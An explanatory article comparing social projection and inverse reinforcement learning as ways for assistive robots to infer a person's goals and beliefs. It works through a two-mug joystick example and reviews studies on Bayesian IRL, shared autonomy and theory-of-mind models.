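# Social projection and inverse reinforcement learning: two ways for an assistive robot to infer what a person wants

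## What an assistive robot has to work out about a person

An assistive robot helps a person with everyday physical tasks such as eating, drinking or setting a table. Some are arms that attach to a wheelchair, some are the wheelchairs themselves, and researchers are working towards household robots that would load a dishwasher the way its owner likes. The robot needs a human model, which is an account of what the person wants, what they perceive and believe, and how they act on those wants and beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and social projection are two approaches to building this model. IRL looks for the wants that best explain what the person does. Social projection starts from the robot's own model of the task and models the person as a variation on it.

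For example, a person with limited arm movement might use a joystick to steer a robot arm across a kitchen table with a red mug and a blue mug on it. A cereal box hides the blue mug from the person, but the robot's camera has a clear view of both. The person pushes the joystick towards the red mug.

A person who pushes the control stick toward a red mug may want that mug. They may also prefer a blue one hidden behind a box, but settle for red because they don't know the blue one is there. Or they may remember putting the blue mug behind the box and be trying to reach it, but have an unsteady hand that sends the stick the wrong way. The push looks the same to the robot in all three cases, but the right help differs. In the first case, the arm should go to the red mug. In the second, the robot should tell the person about the blue mug. In the third, the arm should go against the literal command,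 which would infuriate someone who wanted the red mug.

If a tremor scatters a person's pushes in all directions, the robot can watch for a few seconds until the scatter averages out, then infer the intention from the arm's general heading. But however long it watches, the robot can't tell from steady pushes whether the person loves red or has never noticed the blue mug, because in either case they will head for the red mug just as steadily.

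### States, rewards and beliefs

Most of the vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which an agent explores an environment and learns which actions to take in which situations to collect the most reward.

A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the task, which here means the positions of the arm, the mugs and the cereal box. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state. The person's actions are pushes on the joystick, and the robot's are movements of the arm and any message it can display or speak. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, but not the reasons for those actions. For example, part of a policy might be "When the red mug is on the left, push left nine times in ten."

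A *reward function* represents why a person acts by scoring states and actions according to how much the agent wants them. A *goal* is a simple case. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) studied how people interpret figures moving through mazes, and modelled the figures with reward functions of this kind. A figure loses 1 for each step north, south, east or west, √2 for each diagonal step, and 1 for standing still, until it reaches its goal. An agent with that reward function takes the shortest route it can find. A richer reward function can express more than a goal, for instance that the person prefers blue to red but would not knock over the cereal box to get something blue. States, actions, the way actions change the state, and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard formal description of a task that unfolds step by step.

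An agent's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states, and it can be wrong. Agents need beliefs because their senses show them only part of the state, which is called *partial observability*. People with opposite preferences can behave identically if their beliefs differ. Suppose a blue mug is worth 10 to a person and a red mug 6, they have time for only one reach, and they think there is a one in ten chance that a blue mug is behind the box. Reaching behind the box is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, while the red mug is worth a certain 6, so they push towards red. A person who knows about both mugs and values red at 10 and blue at 6 would make the same push.

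The robot also faces partial observability, because its camera can detect both mugs but not the user's goal. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, therefore treat the goal as a hidden part of the state, which the robot has to estimate from the user's commands. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, describes the same arrangement in an assisted-eating task. The robot estimates which of three goals the user has in mind, updates that estimate from the user's joystick actions, and moves the arm towards the currently estimated goal. The estimate doesn't take into account what the user has or hasn't noticed on the table.

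### Sharing control of the arm

A joystick is a poor way for a person to tell a robot what they want. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) describes manually controlling a robot with a joystick, head-operated switches, or a sip-and-puff device, which the user works by breathing through a tube, as a physical and mental burden. The burden comes partly from the user's motor impairment, partly from the complexity of the machine, and partly from the interface. A joystick typically moves along two axes, while an assistive arm may have six joints, so users switch between control modes. In the feeding experiment that Javdani and colleagues ran, the arm had three modes, and the joystick controlled a different subset of the arm's movements in each.

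Shared control eases the burden by letting the person's commands and the robot's own decisions jointly move the machine. Many recent papers use the name "shared autonomy" for it. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review the ways of dividing the work, and a common one is a weighted sum:

u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

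Here u_human is the person's command, u_robot is the command the robot would have chosen, and α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Many systems raise α as the robot grows more confident about the person's goal, so when the robot is confident but wrong, the person has less control just when they need to correct it.

Another weakness of blending, as Javdani and colleagues point out, is that nothing checks the combined command. If the person steers left around the cereal box and the robot steers right, either path would avoid the box, but the average of the two drives the arm into it.

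The robot also cannot wait until it is sure of the person's goal, because that would leave the person struggling without help for too long. In the feeding experiment, a system that waited for high confidence in a single goal assisted only 31% of the time on average, and it took an average of 29.4 seconds to first reach its confidence threshold.

With two mugs, the robot can easily ask which one the person wants, and the question "red or blue?" would also let the person know about the mug behind the box. Asking becomes a problem when the robot has to do it for everything. Javdani and colleagues observe that many goals lie on a continuum, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut, and that users cannot specify these precisely. They also cite earlier work suggesting that collaboration suffers when people have to spell out their intentions. According to the abstract of a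 doctoral proposal at the CMU Robotics Institute, describing a household goal in full often requires a person to demonstrate the whole task or produce a cumbersome description of it. The answer can also become outdated, because people change how they want a table set depending on who is coming to dinner, or on a whim.

Preferences can also be collected beforehand, usually by asking people to choose between alternatives in an abstract situation. Newman objects that this method is laborious and that the choices may not match what the same person wants during the task. The robot can still ask a well-timed question, but these problems mean it has to get most of its information from behaviour, which the person produces anyway while doing the task.

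### Social projection and the simulation account

The term "social projection" comes from the study of crowds. In *Social Psychology* (1924), Floyd Allport asked why a man in the middle of a large crowd assumes that everyone agrees with the speaker, even though he can see only the people next to him. Part of Allport's answer was that when we glimpse other people's expressions, "we 'read into them' the setting which for the time is dominating us". The man accepts the speaker's words, so he assumes that the others do too, and their imagined agreement then strengthens his own response. Allport meant the term as a figure of speech, and in several of his examples people misjudge each other.

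Philosophers developed a more hopeful version in the 1980s. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Robert Gordon traces what he calls the simulation account to work that he and Jane Heal published in 1986 and Alvin Goldman published in 1989. On this account, people predict and explain one another's behaviour by running their own decision-making on the other person's situation and seeing what results. The idea is attractive because a brain that already plans its own actions does not need to store a separate theory of how other people plan. Gordon compares the method to video compression, which uses each frame to predict the next and concentrates on the few things that change.

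Gordon treats projection as only the first step in explaining someone else. Observers start by assuming that the other person shares their beliefs and desires, and change those assumptions where the person's situation or behaviour calls for it. This lets them use what they already know while leaving room for the other person to differ. If there is a puddle in a stranger's path, the stranger probably sees it and dislikes wet feet, but a stranger looking at a phone may well walk straight into the water. In the kitchen, the robot would start by assuming that the person sees what it sees on the table, including both mugs, and then conclude that the person can't see the blue mug because the cereal box is in the way.

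Chen, Fong and Soh (2022), in *MIRROR*, applied social projection to shared control with a robot that first learns the task itself and then uses human data only to learn how the person differs from the robot. It is not obvious that this idea from psychology transfers to robots. Gordon's case for starting from oneself depends on people being similar. He argues that for most of human history, people dealt mainly with others who shared their surroundings and culture, so they needed to make few corrections. A robot with a camera and six joints has much less in common with its user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this concern, but they assume that a robot needs less data to learn how a person differs from it than to learn a complete model of that person.

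### Rational action and inverse reinforcement learning

The simulation account was a reply to an older view, which philosophers call the "theory" theory. This view, a common assumption from the 1960s, is that people understand each other by applying general knowledge about minds, most of it implicit. The core of this knowledge is that beliefs and desires together cause intentional actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that an observer expects agents to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. Baker and colleagues call this the principle of rationality.

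This expectation seems to appear very early in life. Baker and colleagues cite experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which infants of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move. When the infants knew any two of the surroundings, the movement and the goal, they could infer what the third was likely to be. For example, an infant who has seen a shape go around a wall to reach a ball expects it to go straight to the ball once the wall is gone.

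IRL also reasons from movement and surroundings back to the goal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and derived three algorithms for it. They wanted to use it to learn skills from people who already have them and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. Optimal behaviour is hard to expect from a person with an unsteady hand, and later versions of IRL, including the one that Baker and colleagues use, assume only that better actions are more likely.

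Fuchs and colleagues explain that an imitation learner fits a model directly to the observed actions, whereas IRL estimates the feedback that produced them and then works out behaviour from that feedback. If someone moved the mugs, a robot that had correctly inferred a preference for blue could plan a new route, while one that had only copied this morning's joystick pushes would have little to go on.

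Baker and colleagues also tested whether people reason in this way. In one experiment, 23 participants watched an "alien" travel to a goal, in some conditions by a roundabout path, and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. A model that inferred goals by inverting a rational planner, and that allowed for a stop along the way, correlated with their judgements at 0.96. A version that allowed only a single fixed goal correlated at −0.03. The method can therefore closely match how people interpret simple movement, if it considers a rich enough set of possible goals. However, the mazes were simple, and the models assumed that the alien could see all of its maze. That assumption fails when a cereal box on the table blocks a person's view, and Baker and colleagues only sketched how to extend the framework to agents with a limited view.

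### Why the two are not strict opposites

Social projection and IRL answer different questions, so they are not rival positions in this philosophical dispute. Social projection provides a human model, and IRL uses such a model to infer a reward function from behaviour. IRL needs the model because no algorithm can infer a preference from a push without an assumption about how preferences lead to pushes. An engineer can write that assumption down as a theory of rational choice or take it from the planner the robot already uses for its own actions.

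Baker and colleagues set out to formalise the theory account, and one of them, Saxe, had already published an argument against simulation, yet they grant that their models make sense as either theory or simulation. Gordon adapts their proposal to simulation, arguing that observers invert their own planning process and that the brain doesn't need a separate model of planning. To find out which account is right for humans, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how observers plan their own actions and checking whether inverting those plans predicts how they interpret other people, but a robot's designer doesn't have to wait for the result.

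Neither approach automatically accounts for what the cereal box hides from the person. An IRL method that assumes the person can see the whole table will take the push as a preference for the red mug. A robot that projects its own camera view onto the person without correcting it reaches the same conclusion, because if the person could see both mugs, the only good reason to head for the red one would be to want it more.

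## How inverse reinforcement learning gets from behaviour to a reward

Suppose someone moves the cereal box, so the person can now see both mugs. A push on the joystick is then evidence of what the person wants. To use that evidence, an IRL method needs a list of rewards the person might have and a rule for how someone with each reward would act. The robot calculates how probable the person's pushes would be under each reward, and assigns more probability to the rewards that make those pushes likely.

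For the kitchen table, the list needs only two goals, the red mug and the blue mug. Other wants are a matter of degree. Someone might want the arm to move quickly but also to stay clear of a full glass of water, and the robot has to learn how far out of its way to go to avoid the glass. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng handled such trade-offs by writing the reward as a weighted sum of known features. The designer picks the features, such as distance travelled and closeness to the glass, and the method searches for the weights.

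### The rule that links wants to actions

The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality, which *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes as widely used in shared control. It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · Q_g(s, a′))

Q_g(s, a) is the total reward the person would collect by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible until they reach goal g. The sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 they choose actions at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one.

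Suppose a push towards the wrong mug lowers the person's reward by 2 units, because the arm has to come back. With β = 1, someone who wants the red mug pushes towards it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and towards the blue mug with probability 0.12. For someone who wants the blue mug, the probabilities are reversed. If the robot starts at even odds and sees one push towards red, the probability that the person wants the red mug rises to 0.88 by Bayes' rule. A second push towards red raises it to 0.98.

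For a user with an unsteady hand, β might be 0.25. Each push gives the robot much less information, so it needs eight pushes to become as sure as it was after two from the steadier user.

| Pushes towards red | Probability of red, β = 1 | Probability of red, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| 8 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |

A push towards blue cancels a push towards red, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

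Using the wrong β makes the robot overconfident or slow. Suppose the unsteady user wants the blue mug, but the robot assumes β = 1. This user pushes the wrong way 38% of the time, so their first two pushes both go towards the red mug about one time in seven. The robot would then be 98% sure that the user wants the red mug.

A value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward. If the designer doubled every cost and halved β, all the probabilities would stay the same. So two systems' β values are comparable only if both systems measure cost in the same way.

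### From single pushes to whole paths

Bayesian IRL applies the same update to any set of reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) · Π_t P(a_t | s_t, R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability the robot gave the reward function R before it saw these actions. The product multiplies the probabilities of all the actions, which in Bayesian IRL come from the Boltzmann rule. If the person has chosen the blue mug on four mornings out of five, the robot could start with a probability of 0.2 for red. One push towards red (at β = 1) would then raise that probability to only 0.65, and a second would raise it to 0.93.

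Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ lists how much of each feature the path contains, and θ holds the weights, so θ · f_ζ is the path's total reward. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f_ζ) over all possible paths. The formula has no separate β because scaling up all the weights has the same effect as raising β. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the feature totals in the person's behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the most entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the totals require, and the method is called "maximum entropy" for this reason.

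To find the weights, the method compares the feature totals in the person's paths with the totals that the current weights predict. If the current weights predict that the arm will pass close to the glass in six reaches out of ten, but the person does so in only two, the method makes the weight on closeness more negative and tries again. It stops when the totals match. When actions have predictable results, the search cannot get stuck on weights that are only locally best. When results are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

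Scoring paths and scoring actions can give different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turning, the action-by-action rule splits the probability evenly at that turning and then splits one half again, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. The path rule gives each route a third. A robot using the action rule would therefore underrate the two routes that share a turning, just because they fork later.

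Ziebart and colleagues compared the path and action rules on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road segment by features such as speed limit and number of lanes, learned one set of weights for all the drivers, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips that the model had not seen. The routes predicted with the path rule shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.7% for the best result with the action rule and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning what drivers care about, and little came from the choice between paths and actions.

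The same model can predict where a driver is going. It compares the routes available from the driver's current position with those available at the start, and lowers the probability of a destination if the route so far would have wasted effort in reaching it. In the kitchen, suppose the gripper starts 40 cm from both mugs, and the person moves it 10 cm, to a point 30 cm from the red mug and 36 cm from the blue one. That movement wasted nothing if the person wants the red mug, but 6 cm if they want the blue one. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to decide where to put objects on a table, so that a person's first movements distinguish one goal from another.

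### What the planning costs

Using any of these formulas requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Q_g(s, a) assumes that the person acts as well as possible after the first push, so the robot has to compute the best way to finish the task from every state the person might reach. It needs a separate plan for every goal on its list. If it is learning weights, it has to plan again each time the weights change.

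In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured how long this planning takes in a standard version of Bayesian IRL. In a toy taxi task with 125 states, it took about two seconds before inference could start. In a maze with locked doors and around 100,000 states, it ran for 55 minutes without converging on a usable plan. Planning for a robot arm is much harder, because the arm alone would have a trillion states even if each of six joints could take only 100 positions.

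Designers of assistive robots avoid this problem by using an approximation of the best action that is quick to compute. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) includes a method for a computer cursor that measures the angle between the user's input and a straight line to each goal. On 194 test movements, it identified the right goal 74.6% of the time when the cursor was a quarter of the way there, and 91.2% of the time at the halfway point. Straight lines work well on an empty screen, but a robot arm often has to move around obstacles. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) instead learns a policy for each goal from several operators' demonstrations, and treats a goal as likely when the user's command resembles what that goal's policy would do.

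### Inferring the goal while sharing control

In shared control, the robot has to update its estimate while the person is still steering, and the person may change their mind halfway. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, designed a method for this:

b_t(g) ∝ P(o_t | g) · Σ_g′ P(g | g′) · b_{t−1}(g′)

b_t(g) is the robot's probability for goal g at time t, and o_t is what it has just observed. P(g | g′) is the chance that the person has switched from goal g′ to goal g since the last step, and Jain and Argall set the total chance of switching to 0.1.

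Allowing for a change of goal lets the robot respond to one much sooner. Suppose the person makes ten pushes towards the red mug (at β = 1) and then decides on the blue one. If the robot assumes that goals never change, it needs eleven pushes towards blue before it favours the blue mug. If it allows a one-in-ten chance of a switch before each push, its confidence in red never rises above about 0.98, and two pushes towards blue raise the probability of blue to 0.88.

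Jain and Argall's robot measures how close the gripper is to each goal and compares the direction of the user's command with that of the command it would choose for that goal. The robot thus uses its own controller as a model of the person's planning. The gap in probability between the two most likely goals determines how much the robot helps. It leaves the person in full control when the gap is below 30 percentage points, and it never supplies more than 70% of the combined command, however large the gap. In the mug example, the robot would start helping the steady user after one push and the unsteady user after two.

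Their first experiment used a single β for all 12 participants, none of whom had a motor impairment. Jain then fitted β to each user in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019). He recruited 24 people without motor impairments and six with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick and half a sip-and-puff device. Each participant first did a training task, from which the software chose the β that best predicted their goals. They then used the arm to fetch objects, pour, and put things in a dish rack.

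Predictions were significantly better with a person's own β than with the values fitted to other participants, which is good evidence that users differ. However, Jain did not compare personal values with a single value fitted to everyone's data, a cheaper option that a manufacturer would consider. Joystick users generally had higher β values than sip-and-puff users, so β partly reflects the device.

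Jain also compared his method with one that uses the whole path so far but assumes a fixed goal. The fixed-goal method did best when people stuck to one goal, but it recovered poorly when they switched. Jain's full method did best after a switch. People finished tasks faster and changed control modes less often with its help than when they steered the arm alone.

Commands were more useful from some users than from others. For the three users with impairments who had the joystick, adding their commands to the distance measure did not improve the predictions when these users kept to one goal. Jain suggests that limited hand movement or tremor made their joystick signals noisier. A joystick may therefore carry less information when the user's hand is unsteady, but three people are too few to settle the matter.

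The robot can also observe more than the joystick. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines the operator's gaze with the robot's motion, and gives the robot more control as it becomes more certain of the goal. *GUIDER* (2026) aims to keep its estimate of the goal separate from the decision about how to help. It produces a probability for each feasible grasp of an object, which different assistance systems could then use.

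### Learning from a hand on the arm

While the robot is moving by itself, the person may push its arm onto a better path. In IRL, this correction is evidence about the reward. If the person pushes the arm away from the glass, weights that penalise closeness to the glass become more probable, because the new path has a higher reward than the old one under those weights. Some researchers treat the corrected path as a demonstration, while others treat the correction as a preference for the new path over the robot's original one.

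Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, asked whether when a person steps in also helps to identify the goal. If the arm starts in a direction that suits either mug, someone who wants the red one has no reason to interfere until the arm turns towards the blue one.

The Yale researchers used recordings from one of their earlier experiments, in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. The robot sometimes aimed slightly to one side or at a hole of the wrong colour, and participants could grab the gripper whenever they liked. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following paths planned in advance. The recordings contained 3,585 corrections.

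Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when people would intervene, using seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. A second version received only one feature, a Boltzmann measure of how efficient the robot's path was. The version with all seven features predicted interventions better, so inefficiency alone does not explain why people intervene. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved predictions for all but the latest corrections, which suggests that people pay more attention to how the robot is moving than to how far it has left to go.

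This timing model was combined with one that inferred the goal from where the person gripped the arm and which way they first pushed it. For corrections during the first 90% of the robot's path, the combined model estimated the block's correct position more accurately than either model alone. With corrections from the last 10% included, it did worse than the model without timing. By then people were usually gripping the arm close to the right hole, so their hand position already indicated the goal. Timing also didn't improve the estimate once the person had let go, since most people released the gripper very near the goal.

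Timing is therefore useful for a short period, after the person touches the arm and before the goal becomes obvious. A robot that could use this period would spare the person most of the work of correcting it, but Wang and colleagues have not yet tested this on a robot in real time. Also, their participants could reach out and move a robot arm, which many users of assistive arms cannot do.

### People who do not plan everything in advance

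Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random slips, as if the person had a perfect plan and sometimes pushed the wrong way. Many mistakes have other causes, such as following a plan that doesn't look far enough ahead. For example, someone may steer the gripper all the way to a mug before noticing that it is facing the wrong way to grasp the handle, and then have to back up.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled people who plan a few steps, carry them out, and then plan again. Each simulated person searches through possible plans somewhat randomly and with a limited budget. When the budget runs out, the person heads for the most promising point found so far. The researchers' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each new action, SIPS gives more weight to the guesses that predicted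 it and discards the unlikely ones. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or does something unexpected, so it never has to solve the whole task in advance.

In one maze, an agent uses its only key on the nearest door, so it can never reach the gem behind the next door. SIPS can still infer which gem the agent wanted, because a planner with a small planning budget could easily make that mistake. The researchers asked eight people to judge the agent's goal in ten episodes, six of which involved an inefficient or failed plan. SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

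*Building machines that better understand human goals*, a release from the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes SIPS as 20 to 150 times faster than Bayesian IRL and accurate 75% of the time. The detailed results vary more, as shown in the table, which gives each method's accuracy after three quarters of the actions and its average computing time per action.

| Task | SIPS accuracy | Bayesian IRL accuracy | SIPS time | Bayesian IRL time |
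|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67% | 92% | 2.55 s | 0.16 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74% | 33% | 0.86 s | 154 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 91% | 56% | 4.15 s | 63.6 s |
| Detecting computer intrusions (20 goals) | 87% | 5% | 28 s | 1,069 s |

Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate than SIPS in the small taxi task, where it could finish its planning. In the doors and intrusion tasks it did no better than chance, because its planning never converged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a version of Bayesian IRL that was given the states the agent would visit, so it could concentrate its planning there. That version beat SIPS in all four tasks by the three-quarter mark, but no real robot would have that information. The main advantage of SIPS is therefore that it can produce a usable plan in time. Most of the test behaviour came from the same planning model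 that SIPS assumes, but SIPS still found the right goal 79% and 73% of the time in two tasks when the behaviour came from five human volunteers.

In 2020, SIPS took nearly a second per action even at its fastest, and it could choose only from a fixed list of goals. Later work kept limited planning but brought back the Boltzmann rule. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models a person who searches a limited distance ahead and then picks better-looking actions with higher probability. It also replaces the fixed list by proposing goals based on the situation. In the block-spelling task, when an "i" is on top of an "n", the algorithm proposes the word "pink" and then checks it against the person's next moves.

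*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) applies a similar method to shared control. The robot keeps proposing new goals as the person works, and compares each joystick command with the help it would give for each proposal. If no proposal fits, the algorithm allows that the person's goal may not be on the list yet, or that the robot may have the right goal but be helping in the wrong way.

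## Inferring beliefs and desires together

With the cereal box put back, the robot's camera can see the blue mug but the person cannot. Plain IRL cannot represent this difference because it takes the current state from the camera. The cursor system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* has the same limitation. The probability of an input depends only on the cursor's position and the goal, not on what the user has noticed. This does little harm on a screen where every target is in view, but it can do a lot of harm on a cluttered table.

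Suppose the person usually chooses blue, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 for blue and 0.3 for red. The person then pushes once towards the red mug, with β = 1 and the same cost of 2 for a wrong push as before. If the robot assumes that the person sees both mugs, the push has a probability of 0.88 if they prefer red and 0.12 if they prefer blue. The probability of red rises to

0.3 × 0.88 / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 0.76

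Now suppose the robot assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the person having seen the blue mug, and assumes that anyone who has seen only the red mug heads for it as reliably as someone who prefers red. A person who prefers blue would then push towards red with probability 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.73. The same push now raises the probability that the person prefers red to only 0.34, so blue remains more likely.

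| Assumed chance that the person has seen the blue mug | Probability of red after 1 push | After 10 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 | above 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

In the top row, ten pushes make the robot almost certain that the person prefers red, even if the person has never noticed the blue mug. In the other rows, extra pushes only help rule out a slip of the hand, so the probability of red soon levels off.

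The robot can also use the calculation to infer what the person knows. In the bottom row, after one push, the probability is 0.64 that the person prefers blue and hasn't seen the blue mug, and 0.27 that they prefer red and haven't seen the blue mug. The probability that they have seen both mugs is 0.09, down from 0.2 before the push.

### The joint formula

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give a general version of this calculation. They call their model a Bayesian theory of mind, "theory of mind" being the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute mental states to others. For a single action, it is

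P(B, R, O, s | a) ∝ P(a | B_1, R) · P(B_1 | O, B_0) · P(O | s) · P(B_0, R, s)

R is the person's reward function, s is the state of the world, O is what the person sees, and a is the action. B_0 is the person's belief before they look, B_1 is their belief afterwards, and B is the pair (B_0, B_1).

The last term is the prior, which is how likely each combination of initial belief, reward and state was before the action. P(O | s) models what the person sees in state s. Baker and colleagues assume that people see in all directions except where obstacles block their view, so this term requires the person's position and a map of the obstacles. P(B_1 | O, B_0) models how people update their beliefs after seeing something, for which Baker and colleagues use Bayes' rule.

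P(a | B_1, R) is the Boltzmann rule again, except that the person now plans from their own belief instead of the true state. Planning is much harder than in plain IRL because the plan has to weigh every state the person considers possible, and it may include going to look before choosing. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), which used an earlier version of the model, considered seven possible reward values for each of three goals. That makes 343 reward functions, and each one needed its own plan covering all the beliefs an agent might hold. A fourth goal would multiply the number of reward functions by seven.

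Later work tries to reduce the computation and design work this requires. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) splits a belief into separate probabilities for where each object might be. Ten objects with five possible places each then require 50 probabilities, instead of one for each of nearly ten million combinations. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) estimates the effort a plan requires from the state the person believes they are in. This is simpler than planning across many possible states, but it treats the person as certain of one state, and someone who is certain has no reason to check behind a box. *AutoToM* (2025) reduces the designer's workload by automatically proposing a model for each situation and adjusting it.

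### Comparing the model with human judgement

To test their model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them from the student's office. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese truck behind the building, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find behind the building. They concluded that the student most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck there, even though that truck never appeared.

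The model produces the same inference. The student would walk past the Korean truck only if they hoped to find something better, and turning back shows that they didn't prefer the Lebanese truck. The table gives the correlation between participants' average ratings and the predictions of four models across 73 animations.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
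| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple cues from the student's movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model in the second row makes the same assumption as plain IRL. It couldn't predict the belief ratings at all, and leaving out beliefs also made its predictions about desires worse. However, the simple movement cues predicted beliefs about as well as the full model, so this experiment is weak evidence that people infer beliefs by reasoning about plans. The full model's score of 0.91 for desires came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of animation, such as whether the student checked the hidden spot, and the model did not predict the small differences within a type.

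A second experiment separated the models more clearly. Baker and colleagues showed 176 people online the path of someone looking for a food cart, but not where the three carts were. Participants knew which carts the person liked best and that the two favourites might be closed, and had to work out which cart was where. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model that assumed full knowledge and 0.61 for movement cues. A robot could use the same reasoning to learn about things its camera can't see. If someone who loves blue mugs steers past the red one towards a spot behind the toaster, they have probably seen a blue mug there.

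Both experiments compared the model's inferences with people's judgements about figures on a screen, which have no actual beliefs. The results show that the model interprets behaviour much as people do, but not how often it would be right about a real person.

### Keeping track of what a person has seen

Robots can estimate some of people's beliefs by watching where they go, without interpreting their actions. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, simulated a person who comes home to find most of the household's objects moved. A robot follows the person around and keeps two maps of the objects, one with its estimate of where they are and one with its estimate of where the person believes they are. Each time it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing and what route they took since it last saw them. It then updates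 the second map with everything the person could have seen on the way.

The estimated object positions in the second map were off by about 0.36 m on average. Some of this error came from the simulator, since errors approached 0.25 m even when nobody had moved anything. The robot then used a language model to choose which misplaced objects to mention for a given activity, such as washing the dishes. Given one object at a time, 77% of the model's choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. Given the whole list, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its choices were relevant.

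Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but all of these figures come from a simulated person who notices everything in view. Their method counts only walls as blocking a person's view, so it would treat an object behind a cereal box as visible. It also requires the activity as an input, so it infers what the person believes but not what they want.

*MindPower* (2025) covers both beliefs and desires. In one of its test videos, David leaves a mug on the kitchen table, and Mia puts it in the dishwasher while he is out. David comes back and looks around. The robot should infer that he wants the mug and thinks it is still on the table, and then fetch it for him. The AI model watches the entire video before it answers, which a robot in a kitchen can't do.

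*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a continuous task in simulated homes. The robot has to watch events as they happen and step in only when a false belief or an unstated goal is hindering the person. If David is wrong about where the mug is but is busy reading, the robot should leave him alone. The task was difficult even in simulation. The paper's own system, which stores the facts separately from each person's beliefs, achieved a precise-intervention rate of 36.6% and a task accuracy of 14.4%. Vision-language models that worked directly from the scene stayed below 12.1% and 3.8%, respectively.

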